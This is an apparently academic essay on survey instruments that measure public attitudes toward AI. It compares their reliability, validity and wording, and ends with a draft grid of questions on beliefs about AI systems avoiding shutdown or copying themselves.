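The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Nomura and colleagues published in 2006, is older than all four. Its 14 statements include one about feeling nervous just standing in front of a robot and one about robots dominating society in the future. Researchers score the answers separately for interaction with robots, their social influence and their emotions. Ladak and colleagues note that Złotowski and colleagues used this scale in their experiment on robots that could disregard commands.

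Other researchers later reworded the scale for AI. Some statements, such as one about standing in front of the machine, don't transfer well to software. Responses to the AI version also grouped differently, with those about concrete uses of AI separate from those about hypothetical ones. A person's view of present AI may therefore not match their view of future AI.

### Four general scales

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has the bluntest items of the four instruments. Respondents rate how much they agree with five statements: that they fear AI, that they trust it, that it will destroy humankind, that it will benefit humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. The trust and benefit items give an Acceptance score, and the other three give a Fear score.

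The original response scale runs from 0 to 10, but Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 with 205 adults in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. An average of 4 on the fear items is therefore slightly below the midpoint of the original scale but indicates clear fear on theirs.

Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, objected that extreme statements such as the one about destroying humankind may miss mixed opinions. The AIAS-4 is milder and even shorter. Respondents rate four statements from 1 to 10: that AI will improve their lives, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in future, and that it is positive for humanity. The score is the average of the four ratings. Before answering, Grassini's participants read about virtual assistants, recommendation algorithms,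 grammar checkers and chatbots, so they probably had everyday tools in mind.

The scale originally had a fifth statement, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Among 230 British adults, answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the other four (0.15 to 0.34), after Grassini reversed its scoring so that a high number meant less threat. Answers to the other four correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77. Grassini dropped the threat item, suggesting that people had misunderstood it or that it measured fear instead of a general attitude. The weak correlations make sense if many people expect AI to be useful to them and also see it as a threat.

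The AI Anxiety Scale shares the abbreviation AIAS with Grassini's scale but is a different instrument. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, it has 21 items, and a high score means more anxiety. On Grassini's scale, a high score means a more favourable attitude.

*Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) presents the ATTARI-12, a questionnaire designed to give a single score for what people think, feel and intend to do about AI. It has four items on each, half positive and half negative. Examples are "AI will make this world a better place", "I am afraid of AI" and "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI". Answers run from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the scores on the negative items, so that a 5 becomes a 1, and then average all twelve.

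The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) is the longest, with 12 positive and 8 negative items. The positive items are mostly about AI's usefulness and benefits, and the negative ones about its dangers. Researchers average the two sets separately. They also reverse-score the negative items, so a high score on the negative subscale means a less negative attitude, which can confuse readers.

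A general score is often most useful as background to a more specific question. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 participants. It described to them an AI that flagged suspicious patterns in people's decisions, such as a loan manager rejecting same-sex couples unusually often. GAAIS scores helped predict whether participants trusted the AI, but participants also trusted it more when its verdict fitted their politics, even after Liu and Moore controlled for those scores.

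### One attitude or two?

Stein and colleagues think of acceptance and fear as opposite ends of one attitude, so they combine them. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* notes that the creators of the GAAIS advise against a single total score. The nurse study still interprets a total GAAIS score.

The evidence that the ATTARI-12 measures a single attitude is weaker than its scoring suggests. When Stein and colleagues tested a model in which one attitude explained all twelve answers, it fitted the data poorly. It fitted well only after they added a second factor for the negative items, which accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation that the items shared. They attribute this factor to wording, but the negative items also differ from the positive ones in content, so it could partly reflect real worries that people hold alongside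 their hopes.

*Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* found that positive and negative attitudes toward AI are distinct, not opposite ends of one scale. Separate scores for the two therefore seem safer, especially in a study of autonomous AI, because people could value its work and also fear its independence.

### How reliable are the scores?

The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how closely the items agree with one another and how many there are. If the items vary by about the same amount, then

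$$\alpha \approx \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. The AIAS-4 has four items with an average correlation of 0.70, which gives 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.90. With the threat item included, the average correlation is 0.51 and alpha falls to about 0.84, close to the 0.83 that Grassini reports for the five-item version.

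These are the figures from each scale's development, with the ATAI figures from its German sample.

| Scale | Items | Answers | Scores | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAI | 5 | 0 to 10 | Acceptance, Fear | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | 1 to 10 | One average | 0.90 |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | 1 to 5 | One average | 0.93 |
| GAAIS | 20 | 1 to 5 | Positive, Negative | 0.88, 0.83 |

The ATAI's figures are low partly because each of its scores uses only two or three items. The ATTARI-12 has the highest alpha, although by the same formula the average correlation between its items is only about 0.53. Its alpha is higher than the AIAS-4's because it has three times as many items.

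Reliability also includes whether people give similar answers later. Stein and colleagues gave the ATTARI-12 to 150 German students twice, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. To check validity, they compared 490 Americans' scores with the same people's attitudes to robots (a correlation of 0.68) and voice assistants (0.60). This is good evidence that the scale measures how much people like AI, but it doesn't test whether the scores are related to beliefs about AI autonomy.

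### What the items cover

The table shows the results of checking every item in the four scales and the robot scale for mentions of AI systems or robots persisting, copying themselves or acting on their own.

| Scale | Staying in operation | Copying itself | Acting independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot attitudes scale | None | None | Robots making judgements; robots dominating society |
| ATAI | None | None | None directly |
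| AIAS-4 | None | None | None |
| ATTARI-12 | None | None | Only in the introduction |
| GAAIS | None | None | AI "might take control of people" |

Someone who agrees with the GAAIS item might be thinking of an AI that seizes power, or of people who can't put down their phones. In the scale's first sample of 99 people, 44 agreed and 36 disagreed. The ATAI statement that AI will destroy humankind is also ambiguous, since it could mean an AI acting alone or people using AI as a weapon.

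Everyone who takes the ATTARI-12 first reads an introduction, printed in full in Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI*, which says that AI lets machines "sense, act, learn, and adapt in an autonomous, human-like way". Researchers therefore can't use the answers to find out whether respondents already believed AI was autonomous, or whether that idea made them like AI less.

None of the four scales has an item about what AI should be allowed to do. Their items are mostly about whether AI is good or bad, which is closest to asking whether it is dangerous. They also include a few forecasts and some questions about the respondent's own plans. An early version of the GAAIS included the statement that AI systems should be banned from making life-or-death decisions, and 67 of the 99 respondents agreed. This item is not in the final scale, whose developers kept only items that grouped well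 statistically.

### Newer scales

Researchers have recently focused on shortening general scales or adapting them to particular settings. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) used data from 1,406 people in Britain to cut the GAAIS to ten items, keeping separate positive and negative scores. *Measuring Public Opinion Towards Artificial Intelligence* offers a six-item scale with a single score.

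A 2025 version of the ATTARI has nine items on work, healthcare and education. One is the statement that, for a serious illness, the respondent would choose a technology with AI over one without. But the item doesn't specify whether a doctor or the AI makes the final decision, and a patient might welcome AI as an adviser to a doctor but not as a replacement.

An older instrument, the Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale, has people rate separately how threatening AI is when it recognises something, makes a prediction, recommends an action or takes a decision. In medicine, people found an AI that decided on a treatment by itself more threatening than one that recommended a treatment. These ratings directly address the danger of operational autonomy, because a human has to approve the treatment only when the AI recommends it.

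No scale published in 2025 or 2026 appears to focus mainly on beliefs about AI agency or autonomy. Stein and colleagues came close to recommending one in 2024, when they suggested that future studies measure attitudes towards "acting" AI and "feeling" AI separately.

### Asking about minds and goals

Mind-perception questionnaires usually ask what a particular machine can do now. Shank and Gott's 16 statements, for example, were about an AI the respondent had encountered, and included "seeks continued functioning". The perceived-autonomy score in the Corion experiments was also about one machine, and was mainly a check that participants had taken in its description.

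A broader set of questions comes from Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. They asked 1,099 American adults to what extent the large language models of 2023, such as ChatGPT, had 14 capacities. Factor analysis put the capacities into three groups. The largest was about thinking and getting on with humans, and another was about feelings. The researchers called the remaining group self-direction, and three capacities were strongly connected to it:

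- seeking power (a loading of 0.86);
- having their own motivations (0.85);
- deciding their own goals (0.74).

These three items are probably the closest that any national survey comes to a short index of perceived self-government. They also link self-government to power-seeking, which theorists usually treat as separate because an AI could seek power to achieve a goal someone else gave it.

The item "controlling themselves" was more closely connected to thinking and getting on with humans (0.50) than to self-direction (0.32). Respondents may have understood it as self-restraint, a reassuring quality in a machine, rather than as running without human control.

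Pauketat and colleagues also averaged all 14 items into one mind-perception score. People who gave AI higher scores tended to see it as less threatening. But the items include being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who credits AI with these qualities has less reason to fear it, so the overall score can't show whether people find a self-directed AI threatening. Comparing the three self-direction items with perceived threat would be a better test.

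### The AIMS survey

These 14 questions come from a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) is the main account of the survey. It uses "digital minds" for AI systems that appear to have faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. AIMS is a collection of separate measures, and the main survey and its 2023 supplement together include all four kinds of question.

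| Subject | Example | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | Current language models' capacity for "deciding their own goals" | Does present AI do this? |
| Possible sentience | Whether robots or AIs could ever be sentient | Will future AI do this? |
| Perceived threat | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA" | Would it be dangerous? |
| Caution | Support for a global ban on developing AI sentience | Should it be allowed? |

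The supplement also has an AI Risk score, the average of three items: that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems (reverse-scored), that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. The control item is relevant to shutdown, but averaging hides how people answered it. Someone who is confident that humans will keep control because they take safety seriously would get a middling score, and so might someone who has no idea what will happen.

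AIMS's main advantage over a one-off study is that it repeats questions. The Sentience Institute ran it in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect more harm from AI, see more of a mind in it and show more moral concern for it.

A trend is only meaningful if the question wording stays the same. The 2023 supplement repeated several moral questions from the main survey without the word "sentient", so people rated robots and AIs in general. If support for treating AIs with respect differs between the two 2023 surveys, the missing word may be the reason.

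Results also depend on who is surveyed. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports that its Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than its nationally representative sample, and that they saw less risk in AI even after adjustment for demographic differences. Grassini tested the AIAS-4 on Prolific users, so the average scores from that test shouldn't be read as public opinion.

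### Making people choose

Agreement ratings are a poor way to find out which of two things matters more to someone. A respondent can agree 7 out of 7 that it is wrong to harm an autonomous AI, and agree just as strongly that it is wrong to harm an AI that expresses emotions. A conjoint experiment instead makes people choose between complete descriptions of AIs.

Ladak and colleagues used this method to ask people which of two artificial beings it would be more wrong to harm. For example, one might be highly autonomous but express no emotion, and the other the reverse. Participants judged 30,238 descriptions in all. No participant saw all 11 features, so each feature appeared in about 19,000 of the descriptions.

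To estimate the weight of autonomy, the researchers compared how often participants chose beings at each level of it, while the other features varied at random. Participants were 6.2 percentage points more likely to choose beings that were "somewhat" autonomous than those that were "not at all" autonomous, and 10.6 points more likely to choose those that were autonomous "to a great extent".

People chose one being from every pair, so beings were chosen 50 per cent of the time on average, and the three levels of autonomy appeared equally often. The estimates therefore imply that people chose beings with no autonomy about 44 per cent of the time, somewhat autonomous ones 51 per cent and highly autonomous ones 55 per cent. For acting on moral judgements, the corresponding rates are about 38, 50 and 62 per cent.

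| Feature, at its highest level compared with its lowest | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| **Behaves autonomously** | **10.6** |
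| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being made for business, entertainment or experiments than one made for companionship.

Autonomy has less than half the effect of moral judgement, but its exact rank in the table matters little, because differences such as the one between autonomy and damage avoidance are small enough to be due to chance. Comparing features also assumes that "to a great extent" means a similar amount of each, and people may not interpret the phrase the same way for autonomy as for cooperation.

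The method also reduces a problem in the first Corion experiment, where people who read only about autonomy assumed that the assistant could feel. In the conjoint experiment, participants might see that an autonomous being expressed no emotions. But about four in ten of those who saw information about autonomy saw none about emotional expression, so they could still imagine it.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that kindness and moral behaviour matter so much because people find AI threatening and care more about machines that seem well disposed towards them. This is still a guess, because the experiment didn't measure how threatened participants felt. The explanation fits the results for cooperation and moral judgement better than the result for autonomy, which increased moral consideration even though independence might make a machine seem more dangerous.

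An agreement rating is better than a paired choice for finding out how much people care about AI at all, because someone who thinks it would be fine to smash any robot still has to pick one from each pair, and that pick looks the same as one made out of concern. The paired choice also covers only what humans may do to an AI, not what the AI should be allowed to do.

Ladak and colleagues defined autonomy in their experiment as behaving "without the need for human control". They acknowledge that this definition treats autonomy as a single dimension, although the kind of control also matters. Some participants may have pictured a machine that doesn't need supervision, while others may have pictured one that refuses it.

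## What do short attitude scales miss, and what captures more?

Most of the general AI scales have high reliability, but none of them includes a question about whether AI tries to keep running or copies itself. Reliability is the consistency of a score, and researchers can raise it by asking almost the same question several times. Validity is how well the score reflects the belief they meant to measure. A very consistent score can still reflect a different belief, or only a small part of the intended one.

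### Asking the same thing four times

Cronbach's alpha, which is $k r/(1+(k-1)r)$ for $k$ equally varying items with an average correlation of $r$, can reward repetition. Suppose a scale consists of these four statements:

- AI systems try to keep running.
- AI systems try to stay switched on.
- AI systems try to remain in operation.
- AI systems try to avoid being shut down.

A short attitude scale can have a higher Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer its statements, than a longer scale that covers more beliefs. Suppose a scale has four statements that all ask the same question in different words. Most people would answer them similarly, so the average correlation between statements might be 0.7, which gives an alpha of 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or 0.90. A scale of twelve varied statements about AI systems staying on, copying themselves and working unsupervised would get less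 uniform answers. If the average correlation were 0.3, alpha would be 3.6 ÷ 4.3, or 0.84.

This can mislead a researcher who wants a general measure. Suppose people hold separate beliefs about whether AI tries to stay on, whether it copies itself and whether it works unsupervised. Suppose each pair of these beliefs correlates at 0.3, and each statement has a reliability of 0.7. The table compares the four statements above with a scale that has one statement on each belief.

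| | Four statements about staying on | One statement on each belief |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with the belief about staying on | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with the average of all three beliefs | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The scale with an alpha of 0.44 measures the three beliefs together much better than the one with an alpha of 0.90, though many journals would reject a scale with an alpha that low. Its alpha is low mainly because its statements are about different things, as the researcher intended. The four near-duplicates are the better choice for someone interested only in staying on, but alpha doesn't help a researcher decide between these aims.

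Low reliability still does harm, because random error weakens the correlations that researchers observe. The formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}.$$

If fear of AI and support for an off switch truly correlate at 0.6, but the fear score has a reliability of 0.65 and the support score 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.52, or about 0.43. The two scores of the five-item ATAI scale had reliabilities of about 0.65 in Germany. If a second attitude had the same true correlation with support for the switch but was measured with a reliability of 0.93, the observed correlation would be 0.52. A careless reader would conclude that the second attitude matters more than fear, although only the reliability of the measures differs.

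### Opposite beliefs, same average

Averaging loses information even when every item is clear and everyone answers carefully. The two invented respondents below rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| AI systems… | Maya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| try to avoid being shut down | 7 | 1 |
| protect themselves from deletion | 6 | 2 |
| work for long periods without supervision | 2 | 6 |
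| act without asking for approval | 1 | 7 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** |

Maya may be thinking of a chatbot that pleads to stay on but does nothing until somebody types a message. Daniel may be thinking of trading software that runs all night but wouldn't resist being turned off. They disagree about every statement, yet both get the same score as someone with no strong views who chooses 4 each time. A law requiring human approval for important actions would address Daniel's worries but do little about Maya's.

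Alpha would not reveal people like Maya and Daniel if most other respondents gave all four statements similar ratings. Separate averages for persistence and autonomy would, because Maya would score 6.5 for persistence and 1.5 for autonomy, while Daniel would score 1.5 and 6.5.

### When researchers merge two beliefs

In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the conspiracy theory that powerful people use AI for malicious purposes from the theory that AI itself may come to control humanity. They wrote five items for each theory and gave them to 300 Americans. One item was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, and another was that AI intentionally collects information to control humanity.

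The two sets of answers correlated at 0.78, and a factor analysis suggested a single dimension, so the researchers merged all ten items into one score with an alpha of 0.92. The published figures imply that each set of five items had a reliability of roughly 0.87, so without random error the correlation would have been about 0.90 (0.78 ÷ 0.87). A researcher who only wants to know who is generally suspicious of AI therefore loses little by merging the two sets.

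But the single dimension did not fit the answers especially well. Two of the three measures of fit that Zhao and colleagues report were acceptable. The third, the RMSEA, was 0.135, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.10 poor.

Two beliefs can be distinct even when they are very highly correlated, and averaging them into one score hides the difference. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.78, about 22 per cent of people are above average on one belief and below average on the other. In a sample of 300, about 65 people would be more suspicious than average of the machine but less suspicious than average of its owners, or the reverse.

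A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly people hold each belief, because it would stay the same if everyone rated one theory a point higher. The average merged score of 3.17 out of 7 doesn't show this either. People could have rated both theories at 3.17, or the theory about humans at 4.17 and the one about AI at 2.17. In a survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, support for developing AI and support for developing high-level machine intelligence correlated at 0.61, but average support was 0.24 points lower for the latter on a five-point scale.

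The merging matters most for the experiments Zhao and colleagues ran next. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Conspiracy beliefs averaged 3.74 when ShopWise needed no instructions from users and 2.83 when it did. They were also higher for a banking chatbot that needed no instructions (3.13 against 2.59), and again for ShopWise in a combined sample of 797 people in the United States and China (3.43 against 2.73). This is strong evidence that people are more suspicious of an autonomous AI.

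The scores don't show whom people suspected, though. The experiments presented autonomy partly as a matter of privacy. Someone who reads that a bank's chatbot can personalise its answers without being given any information might well suspect the bank. Blaming the chatbot would be much closer to the fear of AI acting on its own. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check by scoring the two kinds of item separately. Reliability would fall only slightly in the original survey, from 0.92 to about 0.87, but it would fall more in the experiments, which used only five items in all.

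The study's measure of perceived autonomy is also narrow. It had five items and an alpha of 0.95, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.79. One item was that AI could operate independently without any human help. Items that correlate so strongly probably repeat much the same idea, so the score measures operational autonomy precisely but may reveal little about whether people think AI chooses its own goals.

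### Ambiguous verbs

Many survey questions about AI depend on a verb such as "seeks", "wants" or "decides", which people can take literally, as describing a mind, or loosely, as describing a pattern of behaviour. There is only weak evidence that this human-like language has a strong effect on answers, so it may not explain surprising survey results.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI. Articles about catastrophic risks did shift opinions substantially,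 so the method could detect a change.

This result weakens the claim that a few human-like verbs in the news distort public opinion, at least immediately. It is less reassuring about verbs in survey questions, because readers can skim past "think" in an article, but respondents have to decide what "seeks" means to rate "AI seeks continued functioning."

Plain verbs can be ambiguous too. One of Hou and colleagues' statements was that, once AI is advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Someone could agree because they expect that AI will resist, that it will have copied itself to many computers, or that hospitals and banks will depend on it too much. Only resistance is about self-continuation, and hospitals and banks could come to depend on an AI that does nothing unless asked.

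Researchers can find such problems before a survey begins by using cognitive interviews, in which people explain a question in their own words and describe how they reached their answer. Political scientists tried something similar in the 1980s. After each multiple-choice question, interviewers asked people what had been on their minds. They repeated the interview about a month later to see whether both the answers and the thoughts behind them had changed.

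In a larger sample, open questions can capture some of what short scales miss. The Corion researchers used one to find out what people mean by autonomy. Somebody has to read and sort all the answers, so researchers usually ask a small group open questions and then write better multiple-choice items for everyone else.

### People who tend to agree

A habit of agreeing with almost any statement can make people's scores on two unrelated beliefs correlate. If the habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in each score, the correlation will be about 0.2.

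A habit of agreeing with survey statements could have contributed to the correlation of 0.78 in the conspiracy study. The study's two published sample items are both accusations, so a person who agrees out of habit would score as suspicious of both humans and AI.

Researchers usually word half the items in the opposite direction, as in the ATTARI-12, so that the answers of someone who agrees with everything cancel out. This keeps habitual agreement from skewing the average score, but it gives habitual agreers about the same middling score as people who are neutral.

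A forced choice avoids the problem, because there is no statement to agree with. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the last of six surveys of the same Americans, asks users whether their favourite AI system seems more like a tool or a social actor. Those who choose "social actor" then pick its role from a list that includes servant, pet, friend and master. Researchers learn more about what people imagine from these answers than they would from a rating of how "social" the system is.

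But the answers, like those to Quinnipiac's choice between two dangers, show only which option came first. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 4 per cent of American adults would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42 per cent for nuclear war. In the same poll, however, an estimated 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. A questionnaire about self-directed AI therefore needs some ratings as well as choices.

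### Torn or indifferent?

A person who chooses the middle of a scale may have strong positive and negative feelings. Many people seem to have mixed feelings about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that the 2,519 American adults it surveyed in October 2025 saw both risks and benefits. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that many respondents endorsed both hopeful and fearful views, and *Conditional Values* (2026) cites similar evidence from the GAAIS.

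Separate positive and negative subscales preserve this information. Psychologists sometimes go further and calculate ambivalence from the two scores. If $P$ is the positive score and $N$ the negative one, a common formula is

$$\frac{P+N}{2}-|P-N|.$$

The result is high when both scores are high and similar. In this invented example, both scores run from 1 to 7, and the combined score is their average after reversing the negative score.

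| | Positive | Negative | Combined score | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 7 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| Torn | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Indifferent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The combined score treats the torn person and the indifferent one as identical, although a frightening news story would probably affect them quite differently.

Researchers also look for mixed feelings by sorting people into types, such as enthusiasts, sceptics and the undecided. *Conditional Values* points out that if researchers define the types by people's answers to the AI questions, the types are bound to differ on those questions. A stronger test is whether the same types appear when researchers sort people by their broader values alone.

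Even two subscales may be too coarse for beliefs about autonomy. One person could be torn because they like an AI's independence at work but dislike it at home, and another because they want its help but fear losing their job. The formula gives both people the same ambivalence score, so a follow-up question about the cause would still be useful.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no opinion on an issue until they answer a survey about it. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) gives the classic evidence, from interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

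Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered as though tossing a coin. If a share $s$ of people have a fixed opinion, the share who give the same answer twice is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Setting this equal to 13 ÷ 20 gives $s=0.3$, so on this model about 70 per cent of people had no real opinion on the typical question.

People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did, which supported the model. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group whose opinions had really changed.

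Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that several critics reanalysed the same interviews and concluded that people had stable attitudes, which the vague questions measured badly. Converse replied that people who had shown a particular interest in an issue elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it. So a question can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another, and an alpha from a sample of AI enthusiasts may not hold for the public. Smith doubts that people divide neatly into those with and without opinions, and suggests a range from no attitude through weak ones to firm ones.

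Questions about laws that don't exist provide more direct evidence. Smith describes a study by Bishop and colleagues (1980) in which 33 per cent of people in the Cincinnati area took sides on an invented law. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, between 26 and 31 per cent gave an opinion. Many of them seem to have guessed what the bill did from its name. Someone who wanted lower inflation might support the Monetary Control Act because it sounded like it would reduce inflation, although it was about bank regulation.

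These guesses are a serious problem for questions about AI because they aren't random. A man who has never thought about AI copying itself might think of computer viruses when he reads the first item, then answer all four items on the subject as he would for a virus. His answers would be consistent with one another and help to produce a high alpha, even though he had only just formed the belief.

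Surveying the same people again, as Converse did, is the best way to detect random answers. It detects guesses less well, because the same wording may lead someone to the same guess a year later. Asking people whether they had ever considered the question before would help. MediaPost describes a more elaborate measure, an index of "mushiness" that the pollster Daniel Yankelovich developed to gauge how firmly people held the opinions they gave.

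Researchers can also make it easier for people to say they have no opinion. In an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Smith reports that mentioning "don't know" as an option raised the share who gave that answer from 4.7 to 22.4 per cent. People are presumably less familiar with self-replicating software than with their own politics, so the effect could be larger for AI.

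People mean different things by "don't know". In a survey about wind energy, interviewers recorded what people meant by it, and 45 per cent of those who said it were undecided between the options rather than without an opinion. Offering "I can't decide" and "I haven't thought about it" as separate answers would distinguish these two groups.

Dropping all these people from the analysis can also shrink the sample and skew the results. *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance* (Binst, Bircan and Smets, 2025) reports that removing missing answers cut the sample in one study of attitudes to AI from 27,901 to 16,672. The paper's own analysis of European surveys found that people in higher social positions were more likely to give an opinion, so leaving out the "don't knows" gives more weight to the views of the well-off and well-educated. Reporting the share of "don't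 knows" alongside the other answers is an easy way to make the omission visible.

### Which AI?

People also differ in what they think the word "AI" refers to. In the GovAI survey, researchers asked people which of ten applications used a technology, and randomly varied whether they called it AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. The choice of term changed how many people said yes for nine applications, including driverless cars and Google Search, but not for social robots.

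Changing the term doesn't always change the attitude. In another experiment in the same survey, people were about equally likely to say that the technology needs careful management whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both. This may be because careful management is a good idea for almost any technology.

A larger difference appeared between two polls in early 2023. Monmouth University found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 per cent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suggests may have made people imagine something more hostile. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the polls also differed in their answer options and samples and took place a few months apart. In a study of beliefs about autonomy, Monmouth's description would cause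 the same problem as the ATTARI-12's introduction, which describes AI as autonomous.

Open-ended interviews can capture more than short scales because they let people say what they have in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article based on AI-assisted open-ended interviews, argues that polls contradict each other partly because people have different ideas of what AI is. It recommends that surveys specify the kind of AI, the scale of its use and what is at stake.

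IWM Tübingen defines AI in its questionnaire as systems such as ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, repeats the definition later, and asks many questions about a single system that the respondent has named. This makes answers easier to compare between people, but it helps less with comparisons over time, because a person who names ChatGPT in every wave is rating a product that keeps changing.

Researchers could separate changes in people from changes in AI by describing the same fictional system, such as an assistant like Corion, in identical words in every survey wave. If people become more frightened of this assistant, their attitudes have changed. If their view of it stays the same while they become more frightened of "AI", they are probably reacting to new products or news about them.

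The panel excludes people who neither use these systems nor are open to using them soon, even though they might have the strongest views about machines acting on their own.

### In defence of short scales

All these remedies take time. Extra items also cost money to collect and process, and each one takes space from another topic (Fuchs and Diamantopoulos, 2009). A national survey with room for ten questions about AI can't fit a twelve-item scale, however good it is.

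Long scales can also make the answers worse. *Undergraduates’ workplace learning in health sciences education* summarises the arguments for measuring something with a single item. People stay more motivated, skip fewer questions and are less confused and frustrated than when they answer similar items repeatedly. A single item may also be easier to interpret. But its reliability is lower or unknown, it distinguishes less finely between people, and it cannot cover a complicated attitude.

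Allen, Iliescu and Greiff (2022) argue in *Single Item Measures in Psychological Science* that single items have an undeservedly bad reputation. A single item can be appropriate when what it measures is narrow or unambiguous. For example, a large Australian survey measures satisfaction with body weight by asking people how satisfied they are with their current weight, and more questions would probably add little. But Allen and colleagues agree that a single item would be a poor way to measure someone's whole personality.

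Researchers cannot calculate alpha for one item, but they can estimate its reliability from its correlation with a longer scale. Suppose the item correlates at 0.6 with a scale whose reliability is 0.8. If both measure exactly the same belief, only measurement error keeps the correlation below 1, and the item's estimated reliability is 0.6² ÷ 0.8, or 0.45. *A caveat on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales* tested this method on belief in a just world. It found qualified support for single items when the belief was homogeneous, but recommended several items for relatively complex beliefs.

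A good single item can be hard to find. Sarstedt, Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Selecting single items to measure doubly concrete constructs*, explain that experts must first agree that the subject is "doubly concrete", meaning that respondents share a clear idea of both the thing they are rating and the quality they are rating it on. "How autonomous is AI?" meets neither condition, while "Can ChatGPT send an email without asking you first?" comes much closer.

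Low reliability is also less of a problem for estimating averages than for studying correlations. If a thousand people answer a clear question, random errors in both directions mostly cancel out, so the national average can be accurate even when each person's answer is unreliable. The same errors weaken correlations, so a single item is less useful for studying who believes what and why.

This defence is persuasive for specific beliefs, such as whether AI makes copies of itself, but much less so for a general score meant to summarise someone's attitude to AI, because that attitude is broad. So a survey of beliefs about self-directed AI could be short if it measures each belief separately and doesn't average them.

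### A grid of separate questions

The grid below sketches such a survey, pairing each of three properties with the four kinds of question a survey can ask about it. Nobody has validated these items.

| | Does present AI do this? | Will future AI do this? | Would it be dangerous? | Should it be allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying in operation** | How many of today's AI systems take steps to avoid being shut down? | In ten years, how many AI systems will take steps to avoid being shut down? | If an AI system took steps to avoid being shut down, how much harm would this cause? | Should companies be allowed to build AI systems that take steps to avoid being shut down? |
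| **Copying itself** | How many of today's AI systems make working copies of themselves on other computers? | In ten years, how many AI systems will make working copies of themselves on other computers? | If an AI system made working copies of itself on other computers, how much harm would this cause? | Should companies be allowed to build AI systems that make working copies of themselves on other computers? |
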